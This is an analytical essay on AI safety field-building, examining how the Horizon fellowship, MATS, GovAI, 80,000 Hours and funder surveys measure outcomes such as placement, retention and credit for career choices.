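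*AI safety undervalues founders*, a post from November 2025, argues that great founders won't necessarily succeed without help, and cites the start-up incubator Y Combinator. It acknowledges that faster growth might lower the average quality of research, but predicts that the field would achieve more in total.

One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* objected that the best-known founders in AI safety are arguably those who started OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, the companies now building the most powerful systems. The commenter agreed that many more people should found organisations, but thought the best ones had come from people who wrote a lot and developed their own understanding of the problem along the way. This is sign uncertainty again, on a larger scale, because a funder of AI safety can help to create an organisation that makes the danger worse, whereas an investor in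 an ordinary start-up can lose only the money invested.

Coefficient Giving's staff accept that founders are scarce, but think they can find more by spending more time looking. A footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) says that much of their success so far came from people outside their immediate networks. In *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, the organiser keesbrinkmans (2026) describes a similar experience with a much smaller programme, a two-week course in San Francisco for people who want to start AI safety organisations. Two days of posting about it everywhere produced five sign-ups, three of them spam. The organisers then emailed people they thought would be suitable, filled 30 places within days and had to turn some good applicants away. They found that the emails brought in the most capable participants. The course was due to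 begin on 3 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many of the 30 will start an organisation.

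## What became of the fellows

Fellowships, unlike Coefficient Giving's call for founders, have run long enough for their graduates' careers to be followed. Programmes publish a lot about those careers, mostly when recruiting applicants or raising money. They report that between 78% and 100% of graduates stay in the field, depending on the programme and the year. But these groups of graduates are often small, and in one of the main surveys more than half did not answer.

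### Placing technical experts in Washington

Open Philanthropy's government fellowship grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who helped to launch the think tank in 2019, ran its research on the AI workforce and recruited staff. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and he knew of few programmes where he could send the technical people. Open Philanthropy agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no non-profit and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy housed the programme, though he says he managed it independently.

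Open Philanthropy advertised the Technology Policy Fellowship in 2021 to people who knew about AI, biosecurity or related subjects, and expected most of them to be new to policy. Applicants could aim for a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank, but recent graduates could apply only to think tanks, as junior fellows. All applicants needed the right to work in the United States, and non-citizens might be unable to take posts that required a security clearance.

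Successful applicants still needed a placement. Those bound for agencies and think tanks first trained for about seven hours a week over eight weeks, mostly online. They studied how government works and practised writing for policymakers, and could keep their job or continue their degree. They then had two months to find a host. Open Philanthropy's staff helped them choose offices to approach, introduced them to hiring managers and coached them for interviews, but the hosts decided whom to accept. Anyone who had not found a host by the deadline had to leave the programme.

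Congressional fellows followed a faster schedule. They moved to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner organisation, then had three weeks to find an office. The programme paid them from the start of training.

The host directed the fellow's full-time work but did not have to fund their salary. Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly through a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organisation. The first term lasted 12 months, or six for junior fellows, and all fellows could ask to renew once.

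The first 15 fellows started in the summer of 2022. Open Philanthropy listed ten at think tanks, three at federal agencies and two in the Senate. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Only three of the AI fellows went into government, so they did little to ease the shortage of AI experts there. One joined the federal cybersecurity agency, one joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and one joined a Senate subcommittee on space and science.

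The fellows were also less new to policy than the call had suggested. At least six had already worked for the government or for organisations that advise it. One had directed federal relations for the American Psychological Association and held a science policy fellowship at a federal agency. Another returned to the CSET project where she had previously been a fellow. Fellows with this kind of experience might well have found policy jobs without Open Philanthropy.

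### Horizon's growth and costs

After one round, Zwetsloot moved the programme into a new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He had always planned to do this, with Open Philanthropy as one of several funders. Horizon says it takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Politico questioned this independence in a 2023 investigation.

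The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class of 11 fellows and four junior fellows, or just under $200,000 each. One term's salaries for the class would come to about $1.3 million at the rates Horizon paid a year later. The rest presumably paid for benefits, training, staff and second terms. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

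The classes have more than doubled in size. In a January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had another 35 in training. Horizon said its staff's capacity was the main limit on further expansion.

Horizon fellows' pay also rose between the 2026 and 2027 classes. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists the 2026 salaries, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, which reproduces Horizon's latest call for applications, lists those for 2027.

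| Base salary per year | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | Not offered |
| 2026 class | $75,000 | $113,000 | Not offered |
| 2027 class | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more |

An ordinary fellow in the 2027 class will also receive $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. That brings the total to about $150,000 a year, not counting what Horizon spends on training and staff.

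In 2023 Zwetsloot said that a fellowship that paid too well would attract people unwilling to live on a government salary afterwards. The new rates make that more likely, particularly for senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience. But without higher pay, Horizon might not be able to recruit senior people at all.

Some fellows work for two hosts. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* describes a biosecurity graduate who planned to start at a think tank, the Council on Strategic Risks, and then move to the executive branch. A count of first placements doesn't include the government jobs that can follow a think tank placement.

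Zwetsloot's best example of an early result was a fellow who helped run the federal programme that gave out free COVID-19 tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He expected most benefits to be vaguer and slower to appear, such as having enough people around who could answer a policymaker's question about technology. He also said that fellowships were too small to solve the government's shortage of technical staff, and that it needed its own permanent experts.

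In 2025 Horizon began a cheaper programme, the Career Accelerator, which offers part-time remote training, mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. Its first two groups had more than 60 participants, and Horizon committed about $400,000 in grants to them, less than $7,000 per participant. Someone who is nearly ready for a policy job may need only a little money and advice. How the programme compares with the fellowship depends on how many participants get policy jobs, and Horizon did not give that rate in its January advertisement.

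### What a placement rate measures

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reported in its evaluation *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that all of Horizon's fellows, then more than 50, had found a host. Horizon gave the same 100% rate in *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, its summer 2025 call for applicants, and again in January 2026.

The placement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because hosts do not pay the fellows. Open Philanthropy had expected nearly everyone to find a place, since similar programmes already had more demand than they could meet. TechCongress, which sends technologists to work in Congress, received seven offers for each of its fellows in 2020. In 2019, about 100 offices wanted one of the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An office that accepts a trained expert for free may still be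 unwilling or unable to hire the same person with its own budget.

The placement rate also depends on who counts as a fellow. In Open Philanthropy's original design, people became fellows only once they had found a host, so the rate would always be 100%, even if half of those selected gave up while looking. Horizon's latest call uses the word for everyone it selects, so its rate could fall. Binghamton University reproduces the July 2026 wording, "nearly 100%", so perhaps someone in the 2026 class did not find a host.

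### Why 100% became "over 90%"

Founders Pledge also reported that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy and public service. It did not date its evaluation, but it referred to an article from the end of November 2023 and called Antony Blinken the secretary of state, a post he held until January 2025. Horizon later reported lower figures.

| Date | Where it appeared | Graduates still in policy or government |
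|---|---|---|
| Between late 2023 and January 2025 | Founders Pledge's evaluation | 100% of those who had finished |
| Summer 2025 | Horizon's call for applicants | More than 90% |
| January 2026 | Horizon's job advertisement | "A large majority" |
| July 2026 | Horizon's call for applicants | Over 90% |

All of these could be accurate. Fellowships last up to two years, so few fellows had finished when Founders Pledge was writing. If it wrote near the start of that period, at most the 15 people in the first class had finished, and a single departure would have cut the rate to 93%. Suppose all 15 stayed, and by 2025 another 35 people had finished, of whom four had left. The overall rate would be 46 out of 50, or 92%. The later groups' rate would be 89%, slightly lower than the first class's, but a difference of a few people could easily be chance.

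None of the figures is strictly a retention rate, because none covers a fixed period. Horizon Institute for Public Service's 2025 call and its successor refer to graduates who moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship. A graduate who took such a job in 2023 and left for a start-up in 2025 would still fit that description. A rate for everyone who finished at least two years ago would be more useful, but Horizon had few such graduates until recently.

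The definition of "policy and government" is also broad. It includes think tanks, so the figure does not measure how many graduates the government employs. Nor does it measure how many work on AI, since Horizon also places people in biotechnology and other subjects. Founders Pledge wrote that it was too early to judge the long-run effect on careers with confidence. It relied partly on interviews with several fellows, all of whom said they planned to remain in public service.

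Still, these figures are better evidence than the placement rate, because once a fellowship ends, another employer has to be willing to pay the graduate's salary. More than nine in ten graduates found such an employer.

### How research fellowships work

Research fellowships give people a mentor and a project instead of assigning them to an office. Dozens of broadly similar entry routes now exist. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists programmes that take applicants from outside the usual academic and company channels, cover their costs, and expect real work by the end. AI companies have started to offer them too. Anthropic, for example, runs a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

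The largest programme for technical research is MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 podcast interview from The Cognitive Revolution, put the number of alumni at 446. Fellows work for 12 weeks with an experienced researcher, often from an AI company or a safety organisation. They also get office space, seminars and the company of other fellows. Some continue their projects in an extension. In 2023, fellows received $4,800 a month.

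MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in the summer of 2026. A language model first removed those who clearly fell short. For the main research track, models then scored the remaining applications for research skill, technical ability and soft skills, and about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked them, and the highest-ranked applicants received offers.

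GovAI's fellowship covers policy. Fellows spend about two weeks exploring topics, agree a proposal with a supervisor, and use the rest of their three months to write a report, article or paper, according to GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. GovAI also has an "applied track" for work other than research, in which partner organisations propose the projects. The AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving have both proposed some.

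GovAI opened a permanent Washington office in the past year and reports having 13 fellows there in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026 (GovAI 2026). It has also started a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Nobody on that course needs a placement, so the usual measures do not apply. A fair evaluation would test whether its graduates do their existing jobs differently, as Ash and colleagues did for judges.

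Smaller programmes follow the same format. Open Philanthropy gave £686,000 to Pivotal Research, whose fellowships guide undergraduate and graduate students through research on global catastrophic risks.

### Where MATS graduates work

MATS has published more about its graduates than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four rounds, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%, and 78% of them were doing alignment research or closely related work.

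The 78% combines two different groups. About 35 people, or 49%, had a job or internship in alignment or AI control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned). Another 21, or 29%, were researching independently. Some independent researchers prefer to work that way, but others do it because nobody has hired them. One respondent called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had applied for safety jobs for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that staying in the field would do much good.

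A funder who wants research done may want to count all 78%. For a funder who wants to supply organisations with staff, 49% is the better figure, and even that includes interns.

Just over half of the survey's respondents had got past the first round of interviews for a job since the programme. Of those in this group who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. About 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often on the web forum LessWrong.

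A smaller follow-up by MATS in December 2024 was less encouraging. It covered people who had stayed on for the programme's extension that spring. Of these, 22% were studying for a doctorate, 17% had not found a job, and 6% were building their skills in industry, outside AI safety. They had had only a few months to look for work, whereas some people in the larger survey had had two years, but they might have been expected to do better than average because they were keen enough to continue after the main programme.

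In early 2026, while recruiting for that summer, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni were working directly in "AI safety/security". This is close to the 2024 result, although it covers a wider field.

### The graduates who did not answer

People who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey from the programme that trained them for it. Suppose 60 of a programme's 100 graduates respond, and 48 of them work on AI safety. The programme can report that 80% of respondents are still in the field, but the rate for all 100 graduates could be anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on what the other 40 are doing.

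| Share of the 40 non-respondents working on safety | Number of all 100 graduates working on safety | Rate for all graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, the same as respondents | 48 + 32 | 80% |
| 50% | 48 + 20 | 68% |
| 30% | 48 + 12 | 60% |
| None | 48 + 0 | 48% |

If only half of the missing graduates are still in the field, the true rate is 68%. About a third of all graduates would then have left, rather than the fifth that the reported figure suggests.

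The same calculation gives a wider range for the 2024 MATS survey, because more people did not reply. The 72 replies and 46% response rate imply about 157 graduates, so about 85 did not respond. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the overall rate would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. If they were half as likely to work on it as those who replied, the rate would be about 57%. The survey does not show which of these is closest.

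MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. If the survey went to all 446 fellows that MATS counted a few months later, only 28% replied. MATS describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

A programme can reduce this problem by looking up the people who did not reply, since many researchers' employers are publicly known. This usually shows where someone works, but is less helpful for learning what they do there, which matters a great deal when the employer is an AI company.

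### Graduates at AI companies

In the 2024 survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was "working/interning on AI capabilities", which means helping to make AI systems more powerful. MATS later corrected the list of graduates in this group and named three jobs, two of them held by people who had answered too late for the main results. Two of the three graduates worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. The third worked on a programme for safety-related start-ups, which few people would call capabilities research.

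MATS asked about the type of work, not the employer, so the 1.4% is not the share employed by AI companies. Someone doing alignment research at Anthropic would fall under alignment. One respondent was about to interrupt a doctorate to do that. People can also disagree about how to classify the pretraining jobs, because one of the two graduates described the work as "alignment and pretraining".

The 2025 survey covered respondents' employers, but the results are not usable. In the most recent group, 94% of the 18 respondents reportedly worked for an AI safety organisation and 100% for a leading AI company. These categories must overlap, unless nearly all the respondents had two jobs. The written summary also gives the share at safety organisations as 50–80% or more, while the table of the same data gives 83–100%.

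There is some evidence that these companies are hard to get into. Most people in the 2024 extension wanted to join one, but the December follow-up found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. That finding is now old, and the companies have grown a great deal since. The 2025 results, though flawed, suggest that more MATS graduates have joined them.

Policy fellowships also send people to AI companies. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* lists DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the places its alumni have gone, along with governments, think tanks and universities, but doesn't give the number who went to each. *Alumni outcomes*, from the research fellowship ERA, describes a woman who worked with the United Nations and the US government, became a research scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. Both ERA and GovAI can fairly count her as a success, so a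 funder who added their totals together would count her twice.

Zwetsloot also had to answer the opposite concern, that fellows who came to Horizon from big AI companies might favour their old employers. In his experience, some former employees were quite critical of the companies because of what they had seen there.

### Organisations that fellows founded

About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, according to its 2026 call. That would be about 45 people but fewer organisations, since many have more than one founder. The start-ups include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which studies how models change during training. In a retention rate, the head of Apollo counts the same as an intern who stayed in the field. For a funder that practises hits-based giving, a few founders who employ other people may matter more than whether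 the rate is 70% or 80%.

Founders vary in how much credit they give the programme. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in MATS's call that the company "almost certainly would not have happened" without it. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought the organisation probably would not have existed in any form without it. The respondent from Timaeus told MATS that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that the programme had sped it up by more than a year.

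GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) credits alumni of its programmes with starting the Safe AI Forum, which arranges international talks on AI safety, and Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs builds safety tests for leading AI companies and simulated environments for training their models. These environments can make a model safer or simply more capable, so part of the company's business may be open to the same dispute as the jobs in pretraining. GovAI now offers would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding.

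### Promising people and flattering figures

MATS accepted about 5% of applicants in the summer of 2026. It tries to select the people most likely to succeed in AI safety research, so good selection would produce a high success rate even if the 12 weeks taught them nothing. When the programme accepted about 15%, its co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. He thought they lacked good alternatives, which is a point in the programme's favour. But their ability also suggests that some of the people MATS accepted would have done well without it.

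Many fellows were already committed. In the 2024 survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. One in five already had a doctorate. This suggests that many of them were not drawn to the field by money alone, though the stipend may have been essential for the other 70%, including people with families or debts.

MATS has tried to estimate its effect by surveying graduates. Of the respondents, 78% said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and people who enjoyed a programme may overstate its influence. Smaller shares reported a specific effect on timing, with 10% saying that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

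In 2025, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The field gains when a fellowship makes someone a better researcher, but if it mainly makes them look better to employers, the field gains only to the extent that employers make better hiring decisions as a result.

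Comparing fellows with similar people who did not get a place gives firmer evidence, and some comparisons of this kind exist for other government fellowships. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* found that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than unsuccessful finalists to have a government job the year after the fellowship.

Programmes also choose what to publish about themselves. ERA's page presents "some" of its alumni, selected because they are working to reduce the risks of AI, so readers cannot use it to calculate what share of all alumni do such work. Horizon's figures appear in advertisements. MATS published its 2024 survey with an appeal for donations, but it also printed criticism, including from a graduate who said the programme had made them feel they had no place in the field and had slowed their involvement.

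The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the background, work and next step of each of the 12 fellows in its first cohort, from 2024. Readers can decide which of those steps count as success and see which fellows already had a career in the subject. One had spent more than ten years as a foreign affairs analyst for the US government.

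## Career profiles and surveys of how people entered the field

Fellowships can only choose among people who already know the field exists and want to try it. Career advice is meant to reach people before that point, often while they are still students. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, is among the largest recipients of Coefficient Giving's funding for training and recruitment.

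### How a profile is meant to fill a gap

80,000 Hours publishes career profiles, each about one kind of job. Its 2026 profile *AI safety fieldbuilding* covers people who run courses, fellowships and events. As is usual for these profiles, it opens with pros and cons, a rating and a note on how deeply the staff investigated the job. It then gives the case for the work, which is that an hour spent training others may lead to many hours of research.

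The profile then argues that too few people do this work. Kairos and Constellation, which support newcomers to AI safety, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 researchers in 2026 but only about 300 people for other roles. IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship. The rest of the profile covers useful skills, ways the work can do harm, and next steps, with links to a job board, fellowships and free calls with an adviser.

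A career profile can help fill a gap only if a suitable person finds it, believes it, acquires the skills and gets hired. It can also do some good by putting off people who would dislike the job.

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for an information security expert to help the groups it funded, and 16 months later it still had not found one. Two of its staff members, Zabel and Muehlhauser, responded with career advice in a June 2019 post, *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. They explained that good candidates had better-paid and more prestigious offers. They feared that governments would try to steal advanced AI, which could put it in reckless hands or intensify a race to build it. They thought that groups working on catastrophic risks could already use 3 to 15 such experts and would probably need more than 25 within ten years.

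Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people who already cared about these risks train in security, perhaps at a large technology company. Anyone who did so but never found a job in AI safety would still have a well-paid profession. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google.

80,000 Hours collected the names of people interested in information security and considered researching the career. By January 2023, nearly five years after Open Philanthropy began its search, it had published a full profile by Jarrah Bloomfield. It soon put security among its top recommendations, and said in *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* that AI companies often described security roles as important and hard to fill.

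### Ten years of changing advice

80,000 Hours has rewritten its advice on all three subjects several times.

| Subject | Early advice | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | Reading list, August 2016; guide for engineers, November 2018 | Full profile, last updated August 2024; learning resources, updated September 2025 |
| AI policy | First podcast episode, June 2017; article on US policy, January 2019 | General profile, updated August 2024; profile of US government work, 2026 |
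| Information security | Form for interested readers, June 2019 | Full profile, by January 2023; top recommendation soon afterwards |

The advice on policy changed most. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, an older profile in circulation by November 2021, advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research. It advised against pushing for a specific proposal that early because it was easy to make things worse by accident, the same concern as Muehlhauser's sign uncertainty.

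The release of ChatGPT prompted a rewrite, 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, which still described much uncertainty about the best strategies but reported that parts of the field might be starting to agree on some ideas. The most recent profile, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, says that carrying out a policy well is often harder than devising one. It names the congressional committees and agencies that matter most for AI and advises most readers against starting in a low-level civil service job. It also warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other AI governance careers, because a bad law is harder to undo than a bad report.

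The profile refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy for practical detail. This free website, run by the Horizon Institute, is for people who are exploring policy work or have already chosen it. It explains how Congress, federal agencies and think tanks work, and has guides to security clearances, networking and the options open to foreigners.

On the technical side, 80,000 Hours reviewed doctorates in machine learning in 2017 and described a faster route for engineers in a 2018 guide, which Catherine Olsson of Google Brain helped write. *AI safety researcher career review*, an older profile, used Olsson as an example because she had started a doctorate on computer models of human vision before moving to AI. It recommended engineering to people who wanted to work on safety but did not want to become research scientists.

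### The turn towards AI in 2025

On 20 March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Niel Bowerman had written the 2019 article on US policy and was by then chief executive. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had also covered many other subjects. It would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, though it kept its old articles online.

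80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons for the shift: AGI might arrive soon, few people were working on its risks, and governments had not yet settled the rules. The staff acknowledged that they were "taking a bet" that might fail. They first wrote that AGI was plausible by 2030. In January 2026 they changed this to "within the next decade". They now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gave neither period a probability above 50%.

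A few years' difference in when an AI system is built matters a great deal to someone choosing a career. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish in 2031, too late to affect the design of a system built in 2030 but with several years to work on one built in 2035.

### The funder's survey of 2020

Open Philanthropy surveyed people who worked on, or planned to work on, what it saw as the most important problems for the long-run future, including AI, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism itself. It wanted to find out which of its grants had brought people into useful careers. Between September and November 2020, 217 of the 242 people invited (about 90%) completed the survey, which took them about three hours. Each received $200 for themselves or a charity. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes the respondents, and other posts in the same series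 cover the method and results.

The survey had two main parts. In the first, respondents listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, compared with people of similar ability and background, and picked the top four. They could name anything, including a parent or a hobby. In the second, they rated 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups chosen by Open Philanthropy, which converted the ratings into points. It gave 1 point for slight help, 3 for help and 10 for a lot of help, and subtracted the same amounts for harm.

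The first part produced 867 answers. About 38% of them named a specific person, organisation, written work or place for discussion. The rest were more general, such as a supportive family, an open mind or "the EA community". Of the specific answers, roughly 40% were organisations, 30% were people the respondent had dealt with directly, 15% were written works and 10% were groups or online forums.

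These figures suggest that personal contact mattered about twice as much as reading, but they undercount written advice. Answers such as "Finding 80K online" counted towards organisations, as did answers about a call with an 80K adviser, so the published totals don't show how much of the credit belonged to the profiles.

University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to all local groups. Four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 40–55%. Those four may have been unusually good at recruiting able people, but some were also older than groups elsewhere, and the funder's advisers may have known more people from those universities.

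The highest-scoring of the 34 efforts received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. Open Philanthropy's staff had thought that a few might prove more than 100 times as influential as the others. The gap was smaller partly because of the scale, which gave a book that changed one respondent's whole career only ten times as many points as a blog that was slightly useful to another. The funder's other ways of counting also spread the points fairly evenly, but none took account of cost.

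### The survey of 2023

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving published some results of a second survey, which 329 people took in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that they included staff of AI companies and safety organisations and some promising people at the start of their careers. Like the earlier respondents, they named their four most important influences without being given a list.

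| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Redwood Research's training courses | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| An online course, AI Safety Fundamentals | 5 | 2% |

60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Her table lists seven writers or blogs, including Yudkowsky and MacAskill, which together received 106 mentions. Some respondents probably named more than one, so the share who credited a writer was between 11% and 32%. The table does not give a total for friends, partners and colleagues.

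The comparison underrates courses and research fellowships, which scored poorly. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and MATS took its first fellows only in the winter of 2021–22. Many fellows had also decided to work on AI safety before they applied, so they may credit whatever changed their minds and omit the programme that got them a job.

Bergal warns against treating the figures as current. She thinks that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often enter the field directly. Both surveys were also done too early to include people who have read 80,000 Hours since it shifted towards AI.

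### One organisation, several percentages

The share of people who credit 80,000 Hours depends heavily on who is asked and how.

| Survey | Who answered | Share crediting 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' user survey, 2022 | Its own users | 61% called it the most influential resource for their career |
| Open Philanthropy's survey, 2023 | People the funder and its contacts found | 20% put it among their top four influences |
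| EA Survey, 2024 | Members of the effective altruism movement | 59% called it important for getting involved; 34% named it among the largest influences on the good they could do |

People who answer 80,000 Hours' user survey are likely to have found the organization useful. The EA Survey is open to a much larger group, but its questions cover effective altruism as a whole, so it provides little information about who took a job in AI safety. When asked about their ability to do good, more respondents named personal connections than named 80,000 Hours. Rethink Priorities' earlier *EA Survey 2020* found that personal contacts were the only factor that had made a majority of respondents more or less likely to stay in the movement.

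The same person can give different answers depending on how a survey asks the question. Open Philanthropy checked 50 of its 2020 respondents and found that about 20% had named an organisation or book among their top four influences, but later put something else ahead of it when choosing from the funder's list. Local groups ranked first or joint first when respondents answered freely, but fourth or seventh when they saw a list. Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th to first or second when respondents saw a list, and its staff suggested mostly ignoring that result. They suspected that people who see an organisation's name sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it.

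### Who gets credit for one person

Bergal also published the stories of nine people, whom she says she partly cherry-picked. One is Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. At 14 he came across effective altruism through Harry Potter fan fiction. He later went to a summer camp and joined a student group at Cambridge. He also had a call with 80,000 Hours, which persuaded him to stop waiting for certainty and introduced him to people in the field. He already knew some of them but had lacked the initiative to contact them. After graduating he did three internships and took a job at Anthropic.

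The camp, the student group and 80,000 Hours could each count Nanda as a success, just as ERA and GovAI can both count the same graduate. Such overlap is common. In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey, 59% of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

The counterfactual effect does not solve the problem, because separate effects need not add up to the combined effect. Suppose a student would enter the field only after both reading a profile and meeting a researcher. Removing either one would have kept the student out, so each is credited with a whole career. If either one would have been enough, removing just one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, even though removing both would have kept the student out.

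Some evaluators deal with this by dividing the credit. When a respondent named coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. The even split is a convenient rule and was not based on measurement. A funder that pays for both the profile and the meeting can avoid dividing the credit by asking what would have happened without either and counting the student once. Coefficient Giving is often in this position, since it funds 80,000 Hours, MATS, student groups and conferences.

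Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. He also credited advice from people in the San Francisco Bay Area, the donors who gave Apollo its first funding, and a personal grant that let him work on AI safety without worrying about money. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, listed seven influences in order of importance. He put his own student group first, an unsuccessful application to another organisation sixth, and the research phase of MATS last. He included the application because preparing it had introduced him to useful ideas.

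Some people would have entered the field anyway, but later. Catherine Brewer, who now works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, thought that friends at Oxford had led her to take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. A list of top influences can give the same weight to an influence that sped up someone's entry by six months as to one without which they would never have entered the field.

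### People the surveys miss

Open Philanthropy chose its 2020 respondents through advisers, some of whom worked at organisations the survey asked about. It asked the advisers to recommend people so promising that an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite charity to keep one of them in the field. The respondents also knew that a major funder would see their names beside their answers. In 2023, some of the names came from organisations that run training programmes and know the people they have helped.

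The funder's judgement also affected the 2020 results because its advisers estimated how much good each respondent's career would do, and Rose weighted the answers using those estimates. OpenAI did much better in the weighted results because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased the good they could do. A funder who thought OpenAI was making AI more dangerous would have given those employees low or negative weights.

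The data leave out people who considered the field and chose something else, and most of those who left. Rose called the 2020 data "primarily data about success stories". Such data can't be used to work out how often an influence leads people into the field. If 25 of 100 people in a field once belonged to a student group, the groups may have had 500 members, of whom 5% entered the field, or 50,000 members, of whom 0.05% did. A survey of the 100 would give the same result in both cases.

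It is also hard to learn about harm from surveys of people who entered the field. For all but a few of the 34 influences rated in 2020, fewer than a tenth of the points were negative, but anyone put off completely would not have been invited. 80,000 Hours thinks it is "pretty rare" for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but admits that such people are hard to survey. To check this, researchers would have to follow everyone who attended a student group or asked for career advice, including those who never came back.

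### What advice costs

80,000 Hours spent $10.4 million in 2024, about three times as much as in 2020, and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it reports that people spent about 579,000 hours with its articles and podcast in 2024, or one hour for every $18 of its budget. Its staff held 1,317 advice calls, which people rated 6 out of 7 for usefulness on average.

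80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in one year, and thinks the true number may be up to three times as high. The organization's whole budget works out to about $73,000 per placement, or $24,000 if the higher number is right. Open Philanthropy spent almost $200,000 per person on its first class of government fellows.

The comparison is rough. The 80,000 Hours budget also paid for the podcast, articles and calls, so it overstates the cost of each placement. But many of the 142 people would have found their jobs without the board, and some of the jobs had nothing to do with AI. A fellowship also pays someone to work for a year, while employers pay the people they hire through a job board.

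80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on paid marketing, mainly social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube videos. Its newsletter grew from 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. Its staff then found that the advertisements were attracting too few of the most promising users to justify the cost, and cut the annual marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million.

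Its service for employers works on a much smaller scale. Since 2023 staff have drawn up candidate lists for 491 job searches, and they know of 24 people who were hired at least partly as a result. A search used to take them two to five hours, so at that rate each known hire took between 40 and 100 hours of work. Language models have since cut some searches to five minutes. Finding people this way is cheap partly because they are already qualified, and someone else may have paid to train them.

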